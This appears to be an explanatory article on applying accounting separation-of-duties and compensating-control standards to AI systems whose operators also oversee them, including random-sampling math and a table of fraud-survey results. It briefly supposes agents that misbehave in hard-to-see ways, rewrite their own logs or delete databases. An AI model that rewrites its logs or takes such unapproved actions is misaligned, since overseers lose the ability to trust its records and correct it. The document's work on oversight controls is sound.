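# Compensating controls when the people who run an AI system also oversee it

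## What it means for an AI system's operator to be its overseer

Separation of duties, which auditors also call segregation of duties, means dividing a task so that no one person can both do wrong and hide it. It is a principle of internal control, the processes an organisation uses to try to keep its operations, records and legal compliance in order. An organisation that cannot divide a task uses compensating controls to limit the resulting risk, such as having a manager read the bank statement or counting cash unannounced.

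The operator of an AI system is the person, team or company that deploys it and directs its work. The overseer is whoever is responsible for noticing and stopping harmful or faulty behaviour by the system. Many people and companies that use AI are both. An AI agent, for example, is a system that carries out tasks of many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A programmer who sets one to work on a company's software may be the only person who looks at what it did. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also test those models themselves. Accountants dealt with this overlap long before AI, in offices too small to employ a second clerk, and most of the terms for discussing it come from them.

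### Four duties and a bank deposit

The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments, splits the handling of money into four duties and gives each to a different clerk. Robert takes cash from customers and carries it to the bank. Angela keeps the accounts and can correct entries in them. Michael checks that each day's deposit reached the bank whole and on time. Beth can sign cheques and approve transfers between accounts. Robert could pocket a payment, but he cannot change the accounts to match, and Michael would find the deposit short. Angela could change the accounts, but she never touches the cash. A clerk who does all four jobs can take the money, void the receipt and then sign off the month's statement.

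Separating duties helps because two people are less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone, and less likely to make the same mistake, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019). A substitute for separation may therefore guard against error but do little about dishonesty, or the reverse. US law follows much the same fourfold scheme. According to the Center, public companies must have controls that give reasonable assurance that management authorises transactions, staff record them, only authorised people have access to assets, and someone compares the records with the assets at reasonable intervals.

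Each duty has a counterpart in an AI deployment.

| Duty | In the cash office | In an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Beth approves transfers | Whoever sets the system's goals and permissions |
| Carrying out the task, or holding the asset | Robert takes and banks the cash | Whoever runs the system and holds its passwords and keys |
| Recording | Angela keeps the accounts | Whoever keeps the logs |
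| Reconciling | Michael compares the deposit with the records | Whoever reads the logs and compares them with what happened |

Authorisation is less straightforward for AI than for cash, because an agent can sometimes start other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines authorisation, for any agent that acts for a principal, as making sure that the agent has a mandate.

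The principal is the person or body the agent works for. When one agent creates another, the new agent should generally have only a subset of its parent's permissions, and someone has to keep track of it for as long as it runs.

COSO, a joint body of five American accounting and auditing associations, publishes a framework that is a common reference for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) suggests keeping logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins for uses with significant impact. It also applies separation of duties to AI, so the person who can configure the system's settings should not have the authority to approve or review its outputs.

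The comparison with handling cash is weakest at reconciliation. Michael works from a bank receipt, which nobody in his office wrote. An operator who reads an agent's log may have only records that the agent and its software produced, and has to check the customer's account or the live database for independent evidence. An agent that assigns work to staff can also undo a formal separation of duties. COSO lists routing rules that create conflicting duties among the risks of automated workflows.

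### Four arrangements in which the duties merge

The simplest arrangement is one person running an agent. That person writes the instructions, grants the access, keeps whatever logs exist and is the only one likely to read them. One person can't separate these duties, as in the Office of the Washington State Auditor's example of a small city with a single accountant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, cites self-reports from overseers who found it hard to stay engaged. Self-reports don't measure how much those people missed, but they suggest that putting a human in the role doesn't guarantee oversight.

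In a second arrangement, one team deploys a system and monitors it. An engineering group might deploy a customer-service agent, set the alarms that watch it and investigate when they go off. The team can separate some duties by having one engineer change the settings and another review the results. Further separation is usually difficult because the people who can interpret the logs are often the people who built the system, and they share a manager and a deadline. COSO warns that monitoring systems need monitoring too, and recommends requiring two people for any change to the rules for detecting problems. Otherwise an engineer could silence an irritating alarm without anyone else knowing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides oversight between companies, with developers building the means for an agent to pause and ask for human input and deployers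 choosing which forms of oversight to use, but this division disappears when one team does both.

A developer evaluating its own model faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the risks of frontier models are inherently difficult to assess and that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected. Few outsiders have the skill to look for these capabilities, and developers have reason to limit who can try, because they want to protect unreleased models and their weights from rivals and thieves. Schuett proposes an internal audit unit that gives the board its own assurance about how the company manages risk, though he concedes that senior management can capture such a unit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) extends the proposal to checks on models,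 the systems around them and company governance. It leaves open how internal auditors, safety teams, external evaluators and the board should divide the work.

A developer with a separate evaluation team is still engaged in self-review, which means checking work that one did, ordered or is answerable for. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, describes a "self-review threat" as the danger that an accountant will fail to properly evaluate an earlier judgment or activity that the current work relies on, whether it came from the accountant or from anyone else in the same organisation. By that standard, an in-house evaluator who had no part in training a model is still reviewing the employer's work.

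In the last arrangement, the operator has a copy of the AI model, rather than a person, do the first check of the model's output, usually because people cannot read fast enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that oversight depends on a reviewer who can keep up with the pace and volume of an agent's decisions. That volume grows with the number of agents. COSO also recommends using AI to check AI, but by comparing outputs across independent models. Two copies of one model share the same training and may share the same blind spots, so the argument that two people seldom make the same mistake does not obviously apply to them. Experiments are needed to measure how far their errors overlap. An operator could use another company's model as the checker, though that may mean sending confidential data to a second firm.

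### Controls and the ways around them

The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls* describes an employee who accepts cash, records the deposit and reconciles the monthly reports. To compensate, the university has the unit's leader review the reconciliation or has another unit do it, and some pairs of small units have swapped reconciliations. Two teams that run AI agents could similarly read each other's logs. But the university calls compensating controls a last resort and holds them to a stricter test than the control they replace. Compensating controls typically act after the transaction is complete, and investigating an error takes more resources than preventing it.

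Accountants sort controls by when they act. In *AS 2201*, the standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB for examining a company's internal control over financial reporting, preventive controls are meant to stop errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls are meant to find what has already occurred. Denying an agent access to the payment system is a preventive control, and reading the payment log on Friday is a detective one. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives priority to prevention. GAO says that managers who need a preventive control but cannot install one should strengthen their detective controls and speed them up.

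A lone operator of an AI system has one advantage over a lone clerk, because software permissions can block an action outright and are easy to set. But the same operator can change them back. This is override, in which a person with authority sets aside a control that binds everyone else. The other classic way around a control is collusion, in which people whose duties are meant to check each other act together to defeat it. GAO treats separation of duties as a defence against override, but an imperfect one because people can collude. An operator who is also the overseer needs no accomplice. A spending limit that this person can lift unseen gives some protection against mistakes but almost none against deliberate misuse, so much depends on who else can change the limit or would learn that it had changed.

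### Four kinds of failure

Honest error is the easiest failure to control, because the person responsible wants to find it. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, an accounting team used an AI process to estimate monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process did not detect the change, and the expense went unrecorded until the team compared actual and expected figures at the end of the month. Nobody had hidden the error, so most of the fix was a better alert.

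Motivated blindness is a harder problem. The overseer doesn't lie but has a reason not to look closely, like a developer with a launch date who reads an ambiguous test result as a pass. IESBA names several things that can lead to it, including financial interest and long familiarity with the people under review. It also lists confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. Asking the same person to look again may produce the same answer because the motive is still there.

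Deliberate concealment by a person includes a clerk hiding a theft or an operator deleting the log of a harmful run. Misbehaviour by the AI itself is different because the system does something its operator neither ordered nor wanted, possibly in a way that is hard to see. The operator may then be the victim and want to catch the problem but lack the time or skill. Fear of embarrassment can also lead the operator into motivated blindness about what the system did.

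Fraud research mainly concerns deliberate concealment by people, so applying its results to AI requires inference. Fraud controls work partly by deterrence. GAO notes that raising the likelihood of detection and prosecution can discourage would-be offenders. But an AI model faces no prosecution, and an operator who makes an honest mistake was not weighing the odds of discovery. Detection carries over better, because a comparison with the bank's records exposes a missing deposit whatever the clerk's motive, and it would expose an agent's stray payment too. Fraud results that depend on fear of discovery are therefore weak evidence about misbehaving AI, though results that depend on a better view of the records are somewhat stronger.

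### Four meanings of "works"

Saying that a control works can mean that it prevents a harmful event, detects one, detects one sooner than would otherwise have happened, or limits the damage. In the billing case, the month-end comparison detected the missing expense. The team then added alerts for changes in a supplier's billing pattern, which were meant to detect the next missing expense sooner. In another of COSO's examples, an accounting agent posts an entry by itself only when its confidence passes a tested threshold, and sends everything else to a person. This prevents errors, at least where its confidence is low. In a third example, a supplier's software update made a contract-reading tool less accurate, and the legal team limited the damage by restoring the earlier version within 24 hours.

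For AI agents the distinction matters most when an action is irreversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and the release of code as examples. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough by itself if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that real-time monitoring is generally available as an alternative. It argues that the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act assume a person can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions, and that both are difficult in practice. To limit damage, an overseer also needs the power to pause the system, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes, and must have that power before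 anything goes wrong.

A control can also work in any of these senses and still be too coarse. Its precision is the size of the smallest problem it would reliably catch, compared with the size that matters. GAO considers a check more precise when people perform it regularly and in finer detail. An operator who looks only at an agent's total monthly spending would notice if the bill tripled, but would probably miss a single invoice paid to the wrong account.

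## Professional standards: what auditors accept when duties cannot be separated

Auditors regularly have to decide whether a coarse check is good enough. A small listed company may have only two people in its accounts department, and the auditor who gives an opinion on its internal control cannot make it hire a third, so the auditor can only judge what the company does instead. In the United States, AS 2201 governs that judgement. The PCAOB has adopted amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026, but they only change a paragraph on planning and add one new paragraph, leaving the rules on substitute controls the same.

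Government agencies, banks and companies that handle card payments work under other standards, which differ mostly in how much a substitute control must achieve and who may judge it.

### How an auditor judges a substitute under AS 2201

An auditor working under AS 2201 looks for material weaknesses. A material weakness is a gap in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, meaning an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors. One material weakness is enough for the auditor to conclude that the company's internal control is not effective.

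The auditor starts with the design of each control, evaluating under paragraph .42 whether it would prevent or detect material errors and fraud if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. In a note to that paragraph, the PCAOB accepts that a company with few accounting staff may have little chance to segregate duties and may use alternative controls, and it tells the auditor to evaluate whether those controls are effective. A lack of separation is therefore not a failure by itself, but the alternative controls must still achieve the company's control objectives.

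Suppose a storekeeper has both the key to a stockroom and the ledger of its contents. A purchasing manager could count the parts from time to time and compare the count with the company's main accounts. This could work because the manager is a second person and the storekeeper cannot edit the main accounts. If the storekeeper could edit them, the check would fail. An AI agent that can rewrite its own log creates the same problem for whoever reads the log.

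The condition about competence also matters for AI. A shop owner whose AI agent writes database commands may read every command and still not recognize one that deletes customer records. That review would fail an auditor's test of its design, however diligently the owner performed it.

Managers can override well-designed controls. Paragraph .24 includes controls over management override among the company-wide controls that auditors consider. The PCAOB notes that these may be particularly important at smaller companies, where senior managers are more involved in performing controls. Such a company might rely on closer oversight by its audit committee, the directors responsible for the accounts and the audit. A lone AI operator is more like the senior manager than the storekeeper because the operator can lift any limit, and a sole trader has no audit committee to notice when that happens.

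The auditor then has to find out whether anyone performs the control, and performs it properly. Paragraph .50 ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. If an operator claims to read fifty of an agent's actions every Friday, inquiry means asking the operator about it, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective. Observation means watching the operator do it one Friday, and inspection means looking through the operator's dated notes. In re-performance, the auditor reads the same fifty actions independently and compares the results. Re-performance is the best way to learn whether the operator overlooks faults, because a careful operator with poor judgement would still leave complete notes.

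How much evidence the auditor needs depends on the risk. Under paragraphs .46 and .47, a control generally needs more evidence if it is complex, if it depends on significant judgements, or if the account has a history of errors. An automated control is generally less risky than one that relies on a person, provided that the general controls over the computer system are sound. Auditors also need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working. If the operator read and passed a few bad refunds, that could be enough to conclude that the Friday reading is failing, but catching a few would not be enough to show that it works. Under the PCAOB standard, a control can occasionally miss a step and still count as effective.

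Under paragraph .61, auditors also make their tests less predictable by varying the nature, timing and extent from year to year, for example by testing at a different time of year or changing the number of tests. A company that knew its auditor always examined the March invoices could take special care in March. The rule covers the auditor's tests, not the company's own checks, but an owner who inspects an employee's work has the same reason to vary the timing. Unpredictability is less useful to people who check their own work. An operator can let software choose which actions to review, to avoid picking the easy ones, but will always know when the inspection is coming and who will do it.

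Under paragraphs .63 and .64, the auditor judges the severity of a missing or weak control by how large a misstatement could result and whether there is a realistic chance that the controls will miss it. A deficiency can be severe even if no misstatement has happened. By the same reasoning, someone who lets an agent issue refunds of any size and never reviews them has a severe deficiency, even after a year without a bad refund. Several deficiencies that affect the same account may also add up to a material weakness, even if each is minor alone.

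Under paragraph .68, the auditor considers the effect of compensating controls when deciding whether a deficiency is a material weakness, but a control counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. If an error of $50,000 would be material, a manager's review that investigates only discrepancies above $200,000 does not count. The PCAOB makes a similar point about controls that monitor other controls. They may reveal breakdowns, and so allow the auditor to do less testing elsewhere, but still not be precise enough to address the risk by themselves.

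An AI operator who borrows this rule has to set their own threshold for material errors. Accountants have long practice in deciding what size of error is material, but nobody has settled how many wrong answers to customers, or how much leaked data, would be material for an AI support agent. Without a threshold, the operator can't tell whether a weekly log review is precise enough.

### What GAO, COSO and the card industry require

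The 2025 edition of the Green Book, GAO's standards for federal agencies, replaced the 2014 edition and applies from fiscal year 2026. It requires managers who cannot practically segregate duties, because of limited personnel or for other reasons, to design alternative controls. For smaller agencies, GAO suggests adding levels of review to key processes, reviewing randomly selected transactions and their supporting documents, counting assets periodically, and checking supervisors' reconciliations. Managers may weigh costs against benefits, but cost alone does not justify having no control.

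GAO also has rules for changes to computer systems, which are relevant to anyone who can rewrite an agent's instructions. Someone has to authorise, document and test each change, and someone independent has to review it. GAO suggests giving the design, testing and launch of a new system to different people so that nobody controls every critical stage. Its specific advice on AI is brief. In a footnote, it tells agencies that rely on AI to inform or carry out decisions to design controls over data sources and data processing. GAO does not explain what to do when the same person would both run and check the AI.

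COSO's advice to smaller organisations is similar to GAO's. COSO suggests that managers regularly read detailed transaction reports, examine the documents behind selected transactions, compare physical counts of stock and equipment with the accounting records, and review reconciliations or perform them independently. It describes segregation of duties as a way of reducing a risk and "not an end in itself", so managers should ask whether other controls reduce the risk enough and whether people apply them conscientiously enough.

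COSO also notes that a founder or leader who dominates a small organisation can be a good reviewer, because they know the business well enough to recognise an odd figure in a report, but can typically override the controls. To limit override, COSO recommends a culture of integrity, a whistle-blower programme that reaches the board, an effective internal audit function and capable directors. All of these depend on other people. Someone who builds and runs an agent alone has the same knowledge of the system and the same power to override its controls, but has no colleagues who might object.

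According to COSO, small organisations that buy packaged software have less need for controls over program changes, because only the developer changes the program and staff generally lack the skill to tamper with it. A business that rents an agent from an outside company may likewise be unable to alter the underlying model or, depending on the service, the log. This helps the lone operator, but it protects only part of the system, because the operator still writes the instructions and grants the permissions.

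Small organisations often keep poor records of their controls. Rittenberg, Martens and Landes, who worked on COSO's guidance for smaller public companies, wrote that many companies would prefer to run controls without documenting them. They argued that managers and auditors who have to attest to a control need some evidence that it worked, beyond a statement that management performed it. The PCAOB likewise ranks inquiry low as a form of evidence.

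The card industry has the most demanding rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to companies that store or process card data. It allows a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a company from meeting a requirement as written. The control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and address any additional risk created by not meeting that requirement.

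The substitute must also go "above and beyond" the other PCI DSS requirements, so a company can't count something it already had to do. In one of the council's examples, a company fails to encrypt administrators' passwords when sending them across a network. Long passwords and a lockout after repeated wrong guesses don't compensate, because the standard already requires them and they don't stop an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit. In the council's example of an acceptable substitute, a supplier has not yet released a fix for a software flaw. The company could isolate that part of its network, allow access only from devices that need it, and monitor all traffic to the flawed component.

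The same reasoning helps identify weak substitutes in AI deployments. Suppose only the operator reviews an agent's payments, and the operator tries to compensate by writing a more careful prompt. A better prompt may reduce the number of faulty payments, but it does not replace a separate reviewer, whose job is to catch the faulty payments that still occur and the ones the operator should not have ordered.

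PCI DSS also does not let a company use a compensating control to make up for a task it missed in the past. For each compensating control, the company fills in a worksheet covering the constraint, the control, its objective, the remaining risk, how the control was tested, and how the company will maintain it. An assessor then re-examines the control every year.

| Standard setter | When a substitute is acceptable | What the substitute has to achieve |
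|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Few accounting staff limit the scope for separation | Prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material |
| GAO | Separation is not practical | Mitigate the risk of fraud, waste or abuse |
| COSO | The organisation has a limited ability to separate duties | Address the risk satisfactorily, with conscientious application |
| PCI Security Standards Council | A documented constraint prevents compliance as written | Match the intent, rigour and level of defence of the original requirement |

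These tests can give different results for the same control. Suppose an operator caps an agent's payments at $100 a week and reads the payment log every Friday. If losses of a few hundred dollars don't matter to the business, this could be precise enough for the PCAOB's test. It would probably fail a test modelled on PCI DSS, because the operator can raise the cap and delete the log, and separating duties is meant to prevent both. The PCAOB's test is more useful to a business worried about honest error, while a customer or regulator worried about the operator's own conduct has more reason to ask for equivalence.

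### Advice for offices with very few people

Guidance for small offices usually recommends review by a second person. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* advises state departments to have "at least two sets of eyes" on transactions and operations. A department that cannot divide a task may still support segregation of duties if it has at least one other reviewer and keeps evidence of the review. Often the department head, or someone authorised to sign for the head, reviews and approves the transaction.

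This takes few resources, but the reviewer may have little independence. A department head who ordered the work and wants it finished may sign quickly. The signature shows that a second person saw the transaction, but an auditor would need to repeat some of the reviews to learn how closely that person looked.

Some small units at the University of Florida swap reconciliations, which avoids part of this problem because the reviewer comes from outside the unit and has less stake in its results. Two AI operators who swapped logs this way would each need to understand the other's system well enough to recognise a fault, and would need read-only access to records the other cannot edit. They would also have to resist going easy on each other, since a harsh report one month may bring a harsh one back the next. Three or more operators could reduce that temptation by reviewing in a circle, so that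 nobody reviews their own reviewer.

The university's three requirements for a compensating control resemble those of PCI DSS, but the last one differs. PCI DSS requires the substitute to go "above and beyond" the other requirements that the company already has to meet, while the university requires it to go beyond the original control. For instance, a unit without separate duties might have to reconcile every receipt, where a unit with separate duties could look at a sample.

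Nearly all of the substitutes that GAO, COSO and these small-office guides propose require a manager above the person whose duties overlap. They suit a clerk who handles cash and also keeps the books, but are much less help to an owner who does everything or a programmer whose supervisor can't read the agent's logs. Such people could hire an outside bookkeeper or engineer for a few hours a month. PCAOB allows something similar, in that an auditor assessing the competence behind a small company's financial reporting may consider the combined competence of the staff and the outside parties who assist them.

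### Rules against reviewing one's own work

Professional bodies are stricter about who may judge a control than about who may operate it. An outside auditor may rely on tests done by a company's own staff, but only to the extent that the staff are competent and objective. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are, or low competence, however objective they are. This is awkward for AI because the engineer who built a system is often the person most able to test it and has the strongest reasons to want it to pass.

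Card-security assessors have a similar rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's June 2026 guidance, announced in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, bars assessors from assessing controls they helped design or implement. The rule addresses a common temptation to have the expert who was paid to fix a problem also confirm that the fix works.

Audit firms must also separate duties when they check their own work. ISQM 1, a quality standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards are used in many countries, requires firms to inspect a selection of their completed audits. Nobody who worked on an audit, or served as its quality reviewer, may inspect it. An accountant who practises alone therefore needs an outsider to do the inspection.

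Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, so they can't be as independent of it as an outside firm can be. The Institute of Internal Auditors addresses this partly by presuming that internal auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Its current standards, in force since January 2025, also require internal audit departments to have an external assessment of their quality at least every five years. A department can meet this requirement by assessing itself and having a qualified outsider validate the result.

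Self-assessment with independent validation may suit small AI teams, because the people who know the system do most of the work and an outsider spends a limited time testing their conclusions. Its reliability depends on how the outsider does that testing. Choosing some of the team's tests and running them again re-performs part of the work, whereas reading the team's report and finding it well argued is little more than inquiry. The 12-month rule is harder to apply to AI because, although a year away from a model may give an engineer some detachment, the model will probably be out of use by then.

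Bank regulators have considered self-review of mathematical models, which banks use to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. The people who build a model may be slow to see its flaws. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other federal bank regulators, replaces guidance from 2011. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made throughout a model's life.

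Standing is easy to overlook. A junior engineer may understand an agent perfectly and have no stake in its launch, but still be unable to delay the launch. PCAOB's design test similarly requires the people who perform a control to have authority as well as competence.

The regulators do not require a separate department for validation, their term for checking that a model performs as expected. In their view, the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. For small teams, this means a rigorous review by a close colleague could count for more than a cursory one by a distant department. The colleague still needs enough independence to stay objective, and the regulators name misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest. Developers may test a model themselves,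 together with its users, as part of building it. But the looser requirement about where the reviewer sits in the organisation does not permit developers to validate their own models.

Their guidance also describes "outcomes analysis", a check that compares a model's outputs with what later happened and depends less on anyone's impartiality. If a credit model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 6% did, a favourable review cannot remove the discrepancy. Some AI agents' outputs can be checked in the same way. A support agent's refunds can be compared with bank records and customer complaints, although a subtly misleading answer may never produce a complaint.

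However, the Federal Reserve and the other regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from this guidance, calling them novel and rapidly evolving, and left banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. Until regulators write something more specific, effective challenge is a useful description of a good reviewer, but it does not bind the operator of an agent.

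### A worked example: reading a sample of an agent's actions

Reading a random sample is one of the few substitutes on these lists that one person can do alone. Simple probability shows how much it can achieve.

Suppose one person runs a customer-support agent that answers questions and issues refunds. Each month, software picks *n* of the agent's actions at random and the operator reads them. A share *p* of all the actions are faulty. When the operator reads a faulty action, the probability of recognising the fault is *s*. Any one action in the sample therefore has a probability of *ps* of being both faulty and recognised, and a probability of 1 − *ps* of raising no alarm. If the sample is small compared with the total number of actions, the chance that all *n* raise no alarm is close to (1 − *ps*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one faulty action is

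1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

With one action in a hundred faulty (*p* = 1%), the formula gives these results:

| Share of faults the reader recognises (*s*) | 50 actions read | 300 actions read | 3,000 actions read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 22% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When an agent makes a mistake once in every hundred actions, a reader who recognises every mistake will more often than not find none in a sample of 50 actions. Reading 300 gives that person a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reader who recognises only half of the mistakes has a 78% chance with 300 actions and needs about 600 to reach 95%.

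To have a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, the operator needs *n* × *p* × *s* to be about 3, so the lowest fault rate the check can reliably detect is about 3 divided by *ns*. For a reader who recognises every fault, that rate is about 6% with a sample of 50 and 1% with a sample of 300. For a reader who recognises half of the faults, it is about 2% with a sample of 300.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the faults. A 1% rate of clumsy greetings is tolerable, and a sample of 300 is more than enough to detect it. If the faults are refunds to the wrong person, the business may care about a rate of 0.1%, and a reviewer who misses nothing would need to check about 3,000 actions. Sampling is almost useless against a single disastrous action. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and one of them deletes the customer database, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including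 it, and the review would come after the deletion. The operator needs a preventive control, such as denying the agent permission to delete anything.

A larger sample compensates for occasional inattention, but not for errors the reader cannot recognize. Suppose the company refunds purchases within 30 days, but the operator believes the limit is 60 and has written 60 into the agent's instructions. When the agent refunds a purchase on day 45, the operator reads the entry and approves it, and would approve every such refund in the log. For this kind of fault, *s* is zero, so the formula gives zero for every value of *n*.

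An average value of *s* can also obscure a type of fault that the operator never notices. Suppose half of the agent's faults are wrong amounts, which the operator always notices, and half are late refunds, which the operator never notices. The average *s* is 50%, and a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of catching at least one fault, but every fault caught will be a wrong amount. The operator may fix those, see alarms fall to zero, and conclude that the agent is reliable while the late refunds continue.

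An inattentive reader would catch more faults by reading the same sample twice. If the lapses are independent, a reader who catches half of the faults on the first reading will have caught three-quarters after the second, and the chance of finding at least one fault in 300 actions rises from 78% to about 90%. A second reading doesn't help an operator who is mistaken about the refund policy. That requires somebody who knows the policy, or an automatic comparison between each refund and the company's published terms.

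The operator also can't discover the blind spot from the results. If 300 actions raise no alarm, the operator can reasonably infer that *ps* is below about 1%, but the agent could be making few mistakes or many that the operator doesn't recognise. To separate *p* from *s*, someone else has to read the same actions again, or plant known faults and count how many the operator finds. The operator shouldn't plant the faults, because the test is fair only if the operator doesn't know what they look like. This is the practical reason the PCAOB prefers re-performance to dated notes. The notes record *n*, but repeating the work gives some information about *s*. Estimating how low *s* tends to be requires experiments on people checking their own work.

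The formula can in other ways overstate how well the operator's review works. It assumes that the log is complete and accurate and that the sample is drawn at random from the whole month. An operator who reads only Friday's actions may miss a fault that occurs on Mondays. The formula also counts catching one fault as a success, even if the operator dismisses it as a fluke and leaves the others in place.

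### Professional judgement as evidence

Standards record what experienced practitioners think organisations should do. They are useful because auditors and bank supervisors see many organisations and many failures, and because some of their rules follow from simple logic. For example, a manager should not test the stockroom count against records that the storekeeper can edit. But AS 2201, the Green Book and PCI DSS do not report how often a given substitute control catches a fault or how much money it saves.

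These standards are based mainly on experience and consultation. The bank regulators cite fifteen years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry. GAO considered public comments and the views of an advisory council. Rittenberg and colleagues report that COSO's board and a task force reviewed numerous companies for examples of good internal control before COSO issued its guidance for smaller companies. That review could show which controls a small company can run, but the reviewers would have needed to compare those companies with similar ones that lacked the controls to learn whether the controls reduce losses.

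Agreement among the standards is also weaker support than it appears, because the bodies that write them borrow from one another. GAO revised the Green Book partly to keep it consistent with COSO's framework, so their similar lists of substitutes are not two independent findings. The University of Florida's three requirements are nearly the same as the card industry's.

IRMI's *COSO's New Guidance for Smaller Organizations* makes the more basic criticism that COSO's framework and its guidance for smaller companies never define effectiveness, because they treat controls as effective when managers have "reasonable assurance" of reliable accounts without specifying how much assurance is reasonable. PCAOB's precision rule is more definite because it ties a compensating control to the size of a material misstatement, but the auditor still has to judge whether the control would catch one. Professional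 guidance includes both monthly reviews by a manager and unannounced counts, but a small business choosing between them will find no estimate of what either would catch.

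## Loss surveys: which controls go with smaller and shorter frauds

Unlike professional standards, surveys of fraud losses estimate how losses differ between organisations with and without a given control. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud, has published surveys of its examiners' cases since 1996. The fourteenth edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. Organisations whose managers reviewed accounts and transactions had a median loss 55% lower than those without such reviews. Organisations with surprise audits had a median loss 50% lower than those without, and found the fraud in half the time.

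These figures compare different organisations, so they don't show that the controls reduced the losses. ACFE also left separation of duties off its list of controls, so its results give little evidence of how well any control makes up for a lack of separation.

### How ACFE collects its cases

Between July and September 2025, ACFE ran an online survey open to certified fraud examiners. Each respondent described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024 and answered questions about the perpetrator, the victim organisation and the controls it had at the time. Of the 10,276 responses it received, ACFE used 2,402. ACFE kept a case only if it involved occupational fraud, the investigation was complete and fell within the survey period, and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

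The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it and cost $104,000. A quarter of the frauds cost less than $22,000 and a quarter cost more than $600,000. ACFE mostly reports medians because a few very large cases pull the average up to $1,457,000.

The cases come from 143 countries and territories, but they aren't a random sample of the world's frauds. The United States and Canada supplied 43% of them, and banking and financial services supplied more than any other industry. ACFE acknowledges in *Occupational Fraud 2024* that some of its findings probably reflect which organisations hire certified examiners. It opened the survey to 53,118 examiners and got usable cases from 1,921 of them, fewer than 4%.

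Asking for the largest case also affects the comparison, because examiners who have investigated more frauds will tend to report larger ones. In the 2026 survey, 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the past two years, and 41% had investigated five or fewer. If organisations with good controls discover more frauds, their examiners have more cases to choose from, which would make the controls look less useful than they are.

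### Losses and durations with and without each control

ACFE asked which of 18 controls each organisation had when the fraud occurred. "Management review" means managers check processes, accounts or transactions against company policy. "Data monitoring" means searching data for signs of fraud. A "hotline" can be a telephone line, a web form or an email address. The table gives the median loss and median months before discovery.

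| Control | Share of cases with it | Loss with / without | Loss lower by | Months with / without | Time shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 55% | 10 / 18 | 44% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 53% | 9 / 16 | 44% |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 50% | 12 / 18 | 33% |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 50% | 8 / 16 | 50% |
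| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 49% | 8 / 12 | 33% |
| Formal fraud risk assessments | 51% | $80,000 / $150,000 | 47% | 10 / 15 | 33% |
| Fraud training for managers | 66% | $84,000 / $150,000 | 44% | 11 / 16 | 31% |
| Fraud training for employees | 67% | $85,000 / $141,000 | 40% | 12 / 15 | 20% |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 / $125,000 | 36% | 12 / 12 | 0% |
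| External audit of financial statements | 83% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 33% | 12 / 15 | 20% |
| Internal audit department | 80% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 33% | 12 / 18 | 33% |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 33% | 12 / 17 | 29% |
| External audit of internal controls | 72% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 33% | 12 / 16 | 25% |
| Managers certify the accounts | 76% | $100,000 / $148,000 | 32% | 12 / 18 | 33% |
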